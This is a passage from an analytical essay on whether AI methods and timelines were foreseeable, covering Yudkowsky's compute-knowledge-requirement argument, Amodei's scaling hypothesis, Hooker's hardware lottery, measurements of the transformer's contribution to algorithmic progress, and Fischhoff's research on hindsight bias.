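Mises Wire mentions that people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. But one of them, the engineer Alan Archibald Campbell-Swinton, proposed a method in a June 1908 letter to *Nature* about "distant electric vision". The physicist Shelford Bidwell had just argued in the same journal that good pictures would need at least 160,000 synchronised operations a second, far too many for moving mechanical parts. Campbell-Swinton suggested using two beams of cathode rays (streams of electrons), one in the transmitter and one in the receiver, with electromagnets to sweep both across the picture in step.

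He had described the type of system without inventing a working one. The receiver seemed fairly simple to him, but the transmitter had to turn light and shade into a varying electric current, and he thought that possibly no known photoelectric effect would do this well enough.

The first public demonstrations did use moving parts. In 1926 John Logie Baird showed pictures of only thirty lines, scanned with a spinning disc. Philo Farnsworth transmitted an image with an electronic camera the next year, and in 1937 the BBC chose an electronic system over Baird's. Campbell-Swinton had been right about the method that eventually won. A numerical requirement had helped him because it counted against the mechanical alternatives, but he also needed to know that electron beams existed and could move fast enough. His success shows that such forecasts are logically possible, though a single hand-picked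 example doesn't show how often they come true.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made a more practical argument, which is about dates. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, imagines a conversation in 1988 with Moravec, who predicts human-level AI for about 2010 by comparing the growth of compute with an estimate of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on three factors:

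- the compute available at each date, which people can graph;
- the state of knowledge about cognition and algorithms at each date, which is much harder to measure;
- the compute needed to build human-level AI at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

Let *C*(*t*) be the compute available at time *t*, *K*(*t*) the state of knowledge, and *R*(*K*) the compute that human-level AI requires given that knowledge. Human-level AI becomes possible at the first date when *C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)). Available compute rises and the requirement falls as people learn more, so the gap between them narrows.

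Calculating when builders will have enough compute for a method takes three numbers: how fast available compute grows, how fast better algorithms reduce the requirement, and how far short builders are today. A graph of compute gives only the first. In an invented example, available compute doubles every year and algorithms halve the requirement every two years, so the gap closes by 1.5 doublings a year. If builders need about a million (2^20) times more compute than they have, they wait 20/1.5 ≈ 13 years. If they need 2^40 times more, they wait about 27 years. If the gap is 2^20 but algorithms halve the requirement every six months, they wait less than seven years.

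Moravec used his estimate of the brain's computing power to supply the missing requirement. Yudkowsky replies that evolution built the brain by very different means, so its computing power doesn't tell engineers how much they will need. He is confident that people with enough knowledge could build an equally capable mind with less computing power. Like Moravec, he stresses that the brain's parts are slow and work in parallel. A fast chip can imitate many slow parallel steps by doing them one after another, but slow parallel parts can't in general imitate a long sequence of fast steps.

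He also compares compute with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Moravec's examples of reading and speech programs were evidence that compute was holding AI back, and nobody had such evidence about the power supply. The examples gave Moravec a good reason to watch compute, but he could not work out from them how much would be enough.

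### Endpoints, routes and dates

Yudkowsky considers the eventual arrival of human-level AI one of the rare predictable facts about the future, because people keep working on the problem, they make slow progress, and the brain shows that a solution exists. These reasons don't depend on who will build the system or how it will work. By contrast, he says, the popular 1988 forecast that Japan would come to dominate the world economy had no comparable support.

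Dates are much harder to predict than the developments themselves. People foresaw heavier-than-air flight and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. According to Yudkowsky, some people said two years beforehand that these inventions were fifty years away, while others had said decades too early that they would come soon. He thinks forecasters rarely get the date of a new development right until about two years before it, and often not even then.

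The crossing lines show why an endpoint can be easier to predict than its date. A forecaster can predict the endpoint knowing only that the lines will meet, but she needs their positions and slopes to predict the date. Even the endpoint depends on progress in compute or knowledge continuing until the gap closes.

Yudkowsky made a related point to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that a $1,000 computer would match a human brain in 2023 and that computing would keep getting cheaper at the same pace for decades afterwards. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once machines that think much faster than people were designing the chips. Kurzweil answered that their faster research would keep the trend going. Popper's warning about trends applies here, because human research had produced the trend and Kurzweil's forecast implied that human research would stop being the main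 cause.

Yudkowsky expects estimates of when human-level AI will arrive to narrow only when people are close to it and begin to guess correctly how somebody will build it. If he is right, a good forecast of the date requires a good forecast of the method first.

### How much the unknown factors matter

In comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano and Gwern thought he had misread Moravec. Christiano pointed out that the passage in *Mind Children* is about when a sufficiently powerful computer would be available, and he took Moravec to expect the large effects of AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Gwern read Moravec's later work as treating compute as a prerequisite, so that serious research could begin only once the machines existed. On these readings, Moravec did not infer that AI would arrive as soon as computers were powerful enough, but anyone who wants to predict a date from his argument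 must still estimate how long the research will take.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI forecasting, defended the attention to compute. He argued that progress depends on compute, human research and time, and that compute had grown by many factors of ten while research effort had grown by only a few. Compute was therefore the largest source of change, so it deserved the most care in a forecast. More compute also helps researchers run experiments and makes compute-hungry algorithms more attractive, so some progress in software results from progress in hardware.

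Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, replied that algorithms keep improving even when the amount of research stays constant, because researchers build on what is already known. She asked whether ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 however much compute it was given.

Christiano described a chess comparison that gives both of them some support. The comparison was between Fritz, which won the 1995 computer championship, and the much later Stockfish 8. With modern algorithms, someone could have won in 1995 using about fifty times less compute than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand, so by that measure hardware had contributed more. But the old algorithms could hardly reach the standard of 2015 however much compute they had, so by the later standard software looked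 more important. The comparison measures Yudkowsky's third factor for only one game, and researchers could make it only after they had both programs.

His argument justifies giving wide ranges for dates and not centring them on the year when computers match the brain. He goes too far when he says that ignorance of any one factor invalidates the whole prediction. In the invented example, a forecaster who knows only that the gap is between 2^20 and 2^40, and that the requirement halves every two years, can still predict 13 to 27 years. She needs some grounds for the limits on the gap, but the limits don't have to be exact.

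### From dates to methods

Yudkowsky assumes that knowledge is hard to predict and doesn't prove it separately. His argument applies to methods only by extension. If the graph of compute doesn't show how fast algorithms will improve, it doesn't show which algorithms people will find either. But a forecaster who doesn't know how fast algorithms will improve can still have evidence about what kind they will be, as Christiano's 2016 case for "prosaic" AI illustrates.

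Yudkowsky's own experience suggests that being confident AI will become powerful gives little help in predicting which methods will make it so. He had expected powerful AI for more than twenty years, but he was still surprised by how general the methods behind AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program) and GPT-3 were. He had argued with Hanson about how well AI architectures would generalise without much adjustment for each field. He had meant his claims as lower limits on what AI could do, but he writes that his reaction to the two systems suggested he had forgotten this himself.

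Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that forecasters might be able to extend the curve of performance without knowing what the next algorithm would be. In his model, each algorithm improves with more compute up to a certain range, beyond which the gains shrink quickly. The main benefit of a new algorithm is a larger range, so performance keeps rising with compute after the old algorithm has stalled. Kosoy found this suspicious because she saw no reason why the same smooth relation between compute and performance should hold across very different algorithms.

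## The view that trends continue whichever method is found

A possible answer to Kosoy's doubt is that performance could keep rising smoothly with compute across very different algorithms if enough people are looking for the next algorithm. Thousands of researchers try different ways to improve AI systems, and most of these attempts fail. A forecaster who expects a few to succeed each year can extend the trend without knowing which, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down without knowing which ones.

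In a hypothetical example, 100 teams each have a 3% chance per year of finding a method good enough to keep the trend going. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%, although nobody could name the team in advance. If they copy one another so much that there are effectively only ten independent attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. The view therefore depends on people trying many separate routes. It also depends on successful methods being fair substitutes for one another.

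The view also holds better for some trends than for others. Computing kept getting cheaper through the decades when most researchers ignored neural networks, so that trend did not depend on any particular AI method. Growth in training compute did depend on methods, because companies spent more on it when they saw neural networks keep improving. Benchmark scores depend on methods most directly.

There is some evidence that progress in algorithms is smooth too. In 2013, Katja Grace compared several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports her finding that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over years. Grace called her estimates optimistic,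 because people tend to study problems where progress is fast and easy to measure.

### Inventions that several people made

The older evidence for the view is *multiple discovery*, in which several people independently invent or discover the same thing at about the same time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They attributed these cases to existing knowledge and tools. For example, once people had boats and steam engines, someone was going to build a steamboat.

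Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case and that discoveries made by only one scientist are the ones that need explaining. He thought many of those would have been made by several scientists if the others had not read the first publication and stopped work. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. He still thought talent mattered, because it had taken many scientists to duplicate the work of one like the physicist Lord Kelvin, who shared at least 32 multiple discoveries with a total of 30 other people.

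AI has clear cases of its own, such as *backpropagation*, the procedure that makes gradient descent practical in a network with many layers. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, calculating how much each weight contributed. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general calculation in 1970 to analyse rounding errors, and Paul Werbos proposed a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published one for neural networks in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, traces it back to 1963.

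A later case concerns very deep networks. By 2015 researchers knew that adding layers eventually made a network worse, even on the examples it had trained on. In May of that year Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber published *highway networks*, in which each layer can pass its input *x* forward unchanged. A learned gate *T* mixes the input with the layer's own result *H*(*x*):

output = *T* × *H*(*x*) + (1 − *T*) × *x*.

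In December Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft published *residual networks*, which drop the gate and simply add the input back:

output = *F*(*x*) + *x*.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" presented networks with up to 152 layers, which won the main image recognition competition of 2015. The paper describes highway networks as concurrent work. The two papers appeared seven months apart, so outsiders can't be sure how independent they were, but both groups were clearly working on a problem that the whole field could see.

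These cases show that the inventions did not depend on one person. If Kaiming He and his colleagues had worked on something else, people would still have been able to train very deep networks, perhaps a little later and with a clumsier design. The cases are weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen the inventions, since two people can make the same discovery and both be surprised by it. They also don't show whether or when a method will succeed after it is discovered. At least four people or groups had worked out backpropagation by 1986, but neural networks did not become the dominant approach for another quarter of a century.

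A list of multiple discoveries contains no direct evidence about inventions that nobody made, because it can only include things that people found. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a way to guess how many were missed. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. By chance, about 368 apples would get one hand, 184 would get two, 61 would get three, and another 368 would get none. The ratio of twos to threes is about 3 to 1, close to the 179 double and 51 triple discoveries that Merton and Barber counted. If discovery works like this, people could miss more than a third of what is within reach even when multiple discovery is common.

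Price's model treats every discovery as equally easy to make, which is surely wrong. If some are obvious and others very hard, most of the discoveries made more than once will be obvious ones, and most of those nobody makes will be hard. Merton's argument has a similar weakness, because he could say of almost any discovery made by one person that others would have made it too. Finding out whether the transformer had substitutes requires studying the transformer itself, because counting other inventions can't settle the question.

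### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, applied the view to AI in a memo that he dates to 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his account, clever techniques and new methods don't matter very much, and only about seven things do:

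1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers;
4. how long the training lasts;
5. a training objective that can go on producing improvement as everything else grows, such as predicting the next piece of text or reaching a goal;
6. and 7. measures that keep the numbers inside the network stable, so that training at large scale doesn't break down.

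Amodei's main example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's first two GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a fairly small collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did not make it much better at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei attributes the change to broader data rather than a cleverer technique.

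He sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train reasoning models. Scores on mathematics contests rise roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. Developers began with narrow tasks such as contest problems and are moving to broader ones, as they did with text. In his view, reasoning models required no change to the hypothesis, which already included reaching a goal among the objectives that scale.

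The list is useful, but it makes techniques look less important than they are, partly because of how it classifies them. Residual networks were a clever technique, but they also keep deep networks stable, which Amodei counts among the things that matter. Likewise, somebody has to invent an objective before anyone can scale it. His claim makes most sense if it means that a system needs some technique for each of these jobs, and that several are usually available. That is much more plausible than the claim that techniques hardly matter, but supporting it would take evidence about the alternative techniques.

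The memo did not single out language models either. Amodei says he wrote it as a general document, when researchers were also scaling up robotics and programs that played Go, Dota and StarCraft. A reader who accepted all of it would have known what any winning project would need, but not which project would win. Amodei told Patel that AI had advanced about as fast as he expected, to within a year or two, but that he doubted he would have predicted the specific direction of code, where models have advanced furthest.

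Amodei is also recalling this nine years later, and his company depends on the hypothesis. He remembers that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the memo, which would put it in mid-2018. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, accepts that he has not rewritten his old view to fit events. Amodei says he gave the hypothesis about even odds when he first saw the results of scaling in 2019.

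Patel raised an objection with Amodei that he attributed to Rich Sutton, the author of *The Bitter Lesson*. A system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet, so companies may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that it is a puzzle why models train on trillions of words, far more than people ever see, but he guessed that it probably doesn't matter. Even if the puzzle doesn't affect whether the trend continues, it is highly relevant to whether there is a better method that nobody has found, and a smooth trend is no evidence against such a method.

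### Whether the transformer changed the trend

If AI methods are good substitutes for one another, even a famous one should barely change the performance trend. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over one famous method, the transformer, in 2021. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* describes Christiano as a gradualist, who expects continuous progress, and Yudkowsky as expecting a sudden change at around human-level AI. Christiano had written that past applications of AI owed relatively little to key insights. Yudkowsky asked about transformers, which looked like the key insight behind text prediction.

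A commenter answered him with data from Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that researchers use to test how well a model predicts the next word. Scores had improved fairly steadily since at least 2014, and they kept improving at about the same rate in late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer results appeared. It would have been hard to tell from the graph alone when the transformer was invented. The data went back only to about 2013, so the commenter allowed that progress might have been faster after 2017.

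Gwern disputed that Penn Treebank was a good place to look for jumps, and there is a strong reason to agree with him. The benchmark supplies only about a million words of training text, which is too little to show the full advantage of a transformer. That advantage is largest when the model can train on a lot of text with a lot of compute.

Another commenter on the gradualist side accepted that the older networks fall far behind at larger sizes, from about 100 million weights, but argued that this would not produce a sudden jump, because researchers increase their compute step by step. At the size where they first see the old method stall, a replacement is normally only slightly better. A jump would require people to keep using a method long after it had stopped improving and then find the replacement all at once.

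Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on the transformer having caused a jump. He expected more breaks in the trend before the end, and at some point a discovery with a much greater effect than the transformer. The smooth record up to 2021 therefore fits both men's views.

### Methods that fit the chips

The 95% chance in the hundred-team example depends on the teams being independent. Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gives a reason to think that real teams are not. She calls it a hardware lottery when an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Since teams all buy much the same chips, their experiments favour much the same ideas.

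Her main example is the long wait for neural networks. For decades most researchers used general-purpose processors, which carry out complicated instructions one after another and fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), so these processors spent much of their time waiting for data. Specialised chips might have helped, but ordinary ones were improving so quickly that a special design would soon be obsolete. Companies did build parallel hardware, but much of it, including the Connection Machine that had frustrated Moravec, was designed for logic programs. Students of AI also learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited symbolic reasoning and made neural networks awkward to write.

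Graphics processors, which were designed for video games, ended the wait. In the 2000s a few researchers found that they could train networks on these chips. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. Hooker calls the availability of these chips a fluke.

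She thinks the lottery continues. Capsule networks, an image recognition design from 2017, use unusual operations to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very badly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies build chips for methods that already have customers. This makes it cheaper to improve neural networks and more expensive to try anything else.

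Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and she doesn't claim that capsule networks would have. Her history is more convincing as evidence that hardware can delay a method than that it can shut one out permanently. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for about thirty years before they succeeded. If a method can be delayed that long, a forecaster who says that the trend will continue "whichever method is found" may be right about its direction but very wrong about its speed.

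Her argument is also useful for forecasting. Somebody who looked at graphics chips in 2012 could have inferred that the next successful methods would consist mostly of large matrix multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, and would not depend on long chains of small steps. The transformer fits that description well because it processes all the words of a passage at once in training. In 2020 Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to support networks with less precise weights, and they did. Knowing about the chips narrows the range of likely methods more than knowing the price of compute does, but it still leaves many possible architectures.

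### How much a few methods contributed

Substitution is easier to judge with measurements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms cut the compute language models needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The paper tries to work out how much of that gain came from each algorithm.

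Their measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some error and the new one needs 20, the gain is 5. They trained small transformers and removed improvements one at a time, such as newer ways of telling the network the order of the words, to see how much more compute was needed without each one. Most of the changes gave a gain of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers, predicted a total of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

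That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues compared how methods improve with scale. Their baseline was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design with a running summary before 2017. They trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million weights and fitted a scaling law to the best results of each, after subtracting the part of the error that no model can remove. The exponent *b* was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer with the parts available in 2017, and 0.093 for a modern one. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer therefore changed the exponent much more than the next six years of refinements, which had little effect on it.

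A small difference in slope becomes a large difference in compute. To match an early transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.089/0.067), or about *C*^1.33. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as *C*^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and found a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

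| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| A better division of compute between model size and training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The improvement in the middle row corrected an error. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that they should increase model size and training text equally. The mistake had little effect at first, but the effect grew as models did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post whose author claims no expertise in the subject, suggests that researchers found the mistake soon after it began to matter. If so, it is a good example of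 people finding an improvement at about the time it was needed to continue the trend.

If developers had switched to transformers in 2017 and then invented nothing, the gain over an LSTM would still have risen as their budgets grew. A graph of "algorithmic progress" would have sloped smoothly upwards without any further inventions. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of recent transformers improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with slightly simpler transformers. A smooth curve of this kind can't be evidence that many researchers were finding one substitute after another, because one discovery and a rising budget would produce the same curve.

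The extrapolation is the weakest part of the work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments with LSTMs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the larger figures extend the curves by a factor of at least 100,000. It quotes a gain of more than 20,000-fold from an earlier version of the study, for a budget of about 10^23 operations. Gundlach and colleagues report that if the gap between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller, their total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, and a less careful way of varying the slope gives 17 to 2.16 million. They also acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM, since people have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as conclusively established that algorithmic progress has favoured large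 scales, but the evidence only makes this likely.

The list of changes is also incomplete. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the list undervalues the mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues used a twofold gain from earlier work, while other studies found gains of 7 or 20 times, rising with scale. If the higher estimates are right, the mixture of experts would join the few methods that produced most of the gain.

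Training data is a larger omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained the combinations on up to 10^19 operations. Better data was worth a factor of 12.0, and better designs a factor of 3.7. This supports Amodei's ranking, but the comparison begins with GPT-2, so every design in it is already a transformer. Patel and Han also think the main value of the later designs was to make training possible at sizes where older ones failed, which their small experiments could not measure.

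### What a missing transformer would have cost

If one method accounted for 72% of the gain, the trend depended on somebody finding that method or one nearly as good. A field that still used LSTMs in 2023 would have needed about 352 times more compute to make up for the missing transformer. The compute behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so by a rough estimate this would have taken log(352)/log(4.1), or a little over four years. That assumes companies would have kept raising their budgets, but they would have had less reason to, because ten times more compute removes about 19% of an early transformer's avoidable error and only 14% of an LSTM's.

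The estimate also assumes that nobody would have found the transformer later, which Forethought considers very unlikely. At small scales, a new method has to beat an old one that people have tuned for years, and a modest advantage is easy to miss. By 2026, even a badly built transformer might have been a hundred times more efficient than an LSTM, and almost any researcher who tried one would have noticed. On this argument, growing compute makes the best methods harder to overlook, though it does not determine who finds them or what they look like.

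This is the best case for the view, but it applies only to methods that somebody eventually tries. A forecaster still has to allow for gaps between large advances. Gundlach and colleagues identify two changes with large effects at scale in the eleven years to 2023. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, there is a 40% chance of none in a given five years. Two events are far too few to estimate the rate reliably, and reasoning models may already be a third. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to those models is equivalent to increasing pretraining compute about tenfold.

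The methods most likely to be overlooked are those that perform worse than their rivals at small scale but better at large scale, a problem Gwern described for neural networks. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility without giving an example. One would be hard to find, because someone would first have to fund a very large experiment with a method that had failed in every small one.

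## How knowing the outcome distorts judgements of foreseeability

Many people judged how predictable neural networks were only after neural networks had succeeded. Christiano estimated in 2016 what someone could have concluded in 1990, Sutton chose his examples in 2019, and Amodei described his old memo in 2026. Psychologists have studied such judgements for fifty years and found that people who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, an error known as *hindsight bias*.

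### Three errors with one name

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, divides the bias into three parts. The first is misremembering one's own forecast, as when a researcher who gave neural networks a 10% chance in 2010 recalls giving them 30%. The second is seeing the outcome as inevitable, such as thinking that nothing else could have won once graphics chips were cheap. The third is believing that one could have foreseen the outcome.

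An old document can correct a false memory by showing what the person wrote, but it can't show whether the outcome was inevitable or whether a careful reader of the evidence would have expected it. Roese and Vohs think the three parts of hindsight bias build on one another, so that people who believe they foresaw an event usually also believe it had to happen, but they describe the experimental support for this as sparse.

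Hindsight bias is stronger when people have a good explanation for the outcome. Looking back, they tend to settle on one cause for the result that occurred, even though they can see many possible causes and results when looking ahead. Surprising events can also produce the bias if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. The growth of compute is a simple explanation for the success of neural networks, so hindsight bias should be strong here. It should be weaker for diffusion models, since Gwern wrote in 2022 that he had not seen anyone even try to explain why people should have expected them.

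Self-interest can bias judgements of foreseeability in either direction. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had some control over a failure tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew it would happen. A researcher who spent the 2000s on a rival method has a motive to call the success of neural networks unforeseeable, and a commentator who risked nothing has a motive to call it obvious. Aaronson's statement that he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted that success therefore needs as much caution as Sutton's lesson.

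### The founding experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. In the first, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage was about the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. It mentioned that the Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, that they fought bravely on ground that suited them, and that the British troops suffered from heat and cold. The students then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes.

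One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, a different one for each group, so three of the four read something false. The table gives the average answers of one set of students, with 20 in each group.

| Outcome | Probability from students who read no outcome | Probability from students who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
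| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. Reporting that an outcome had happened raised its judged probability in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The judged odds roughly doubled, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

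The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. It scored 5.8 on a seven-point scale among students who read that the British had won, and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Hindsight can distort histories of AI in the same way. The record that Schmidhuber and his colleagues set on handwritten digits in 2010 now looks like a clear signal, partly because people know what came next. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022) note that hindsight bias can even appear in written work such as Wikipedia articles, so readers can acquire it from a source without having lived through the events.

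The students in this experiment could reasonably have let the outcome affect their answers, because Fischhoff had asked how likely each outcome was in light of the passage, and knowing an outcome can help a reader interpret the facts in a passage. To rule out this explanation, he asked 80 students in a second experiment to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their probabilities for the outcome they had read about were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know the outcome.

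In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. People face the same task when they ask whether researchers in 1990 or 2010 should have expected neural networks to win.

For *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Fischhoff and Beyth asked people just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. Many events that they had considered extremely unlikely did happen, but they remembered having considered hardly any of these so unlikely.

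Paul Slovic and Fischhoff applied the idea to scientific results in 1977. They described experiments to people and asked how likely an initial result was to recur if scientists repeated the experiment. People who learned that the result had occurred gave higher probabilities than people who only imagined it. The question was about future results, so hindsight bias can affect forecasts as well as memories. Someone who has just read about a new method's first success may be too confident that it will keep working.

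### How large the effect is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined the results of 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. With two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so the average person who knew the outcome would give it a higher probability than about 64% of the people who didn't. The effect could be unusually large for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities.

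They also found that experts showed less of the bias. Roese and Vohs report that a later meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues (2004), which covered more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and the bias. AI researchers may therefore also show the bias when they judge the history of their own field.

Repetitions of the founding experiments have given conflicting results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a public register of replications. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered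 Replication Study*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. They had preregistered the study (recorded their plan before they began). FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failed replication, from 2024.

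Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary a lot between people and questions. Fischhoff found a doubling of the odds in small groups of students judging unfamiliar events, so it should not serve as a general correction factor. It can still show how much a shift of that size would matter.

Suppose an observer in 1995 gave neural networks their base rate of 0.1, which scores zero bits under the formula. If knowing the outcome doubles her odds from 1:9 to 2:9, she will later think a probability of about 0.18 was reasonable and credit herself with log₂(0.18/0.1) ≈ 0.86 bits of foresight she never had. With the largest shift Fischhoff measured, a factor of 3.5 in the odds, she would claim about 1.5 bits. On the invented figures used earlier, the trend in compute and the example of the brain could have justified about 2 bits, so hindsight alone could produce a large part of the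 same apparent foresight.

If hindsight doubled Christiano's odds, correcting for it would lower his 10 to 20% estimate for 1990 to between 5 and 11%, but nobody knows whether it did. He tried to judge what a forecaster in 1990 could have concluded, but Fischhoff's students made a similar effort and it helped them very little.

### Obviousness in patent law

Patent law routinely requires this kind of judgement. In the United States, nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, given what was known at the time. Examiners, judges and jurors must therefore imagine the field before the invention, even though they have a full description of it in front of them.

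Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), courts have asked what earlier work contained, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was. They can also consider whether others had tried and failed, and whether the invention met a long-felt need. These facts are useful because people can check them in records from before the invention. Residual networks, for example, solved a problem that was already well known, which suggests that the solution was not obvious. But highway networks had solved it in a similar way seven months earlier, which suggests the opposite.

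In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), the law professor Gregory Mandel published the first experiments on hindsight bias in patent decisions. He gave mock jurors a scenario modelled on a real patent case. They read about the field, the earlier inventions and the problem the inventor was trying to solve. In the foresight version, they were not told what the inventor had found and had to judge whether a solution would have been obvious. In the hindsight version, they knew the invention as well. Some jurors also received instructions describing hindsight bias and warning against it.

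Knowing the invention made jurors more likely to call it obvious, and the distortion was greater than researchers had found in other legal judgements. The warning did not help. Mandel gathered evidence that juries were as biased as individual jurors, judges were as biased as juries, and patent examiners were only slightly less biased.

The appeals court that hears patent cases had developed a different safeguard. It required challengers who said that an invention merely combined earlier ones to show some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court had applied this test too rigidly. It added that a combination may be obvious to try when a field faces a known problem and has a limited number of identified, predictable solutions.

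Both ideas help in judging whether an AI method was foreseeable. Anyone who says it was should be able to produce a document from the time that points towards it, or show that there were few candidate methods. Neither kind of evidence proves that people expected the method to succeed, but others can check both.

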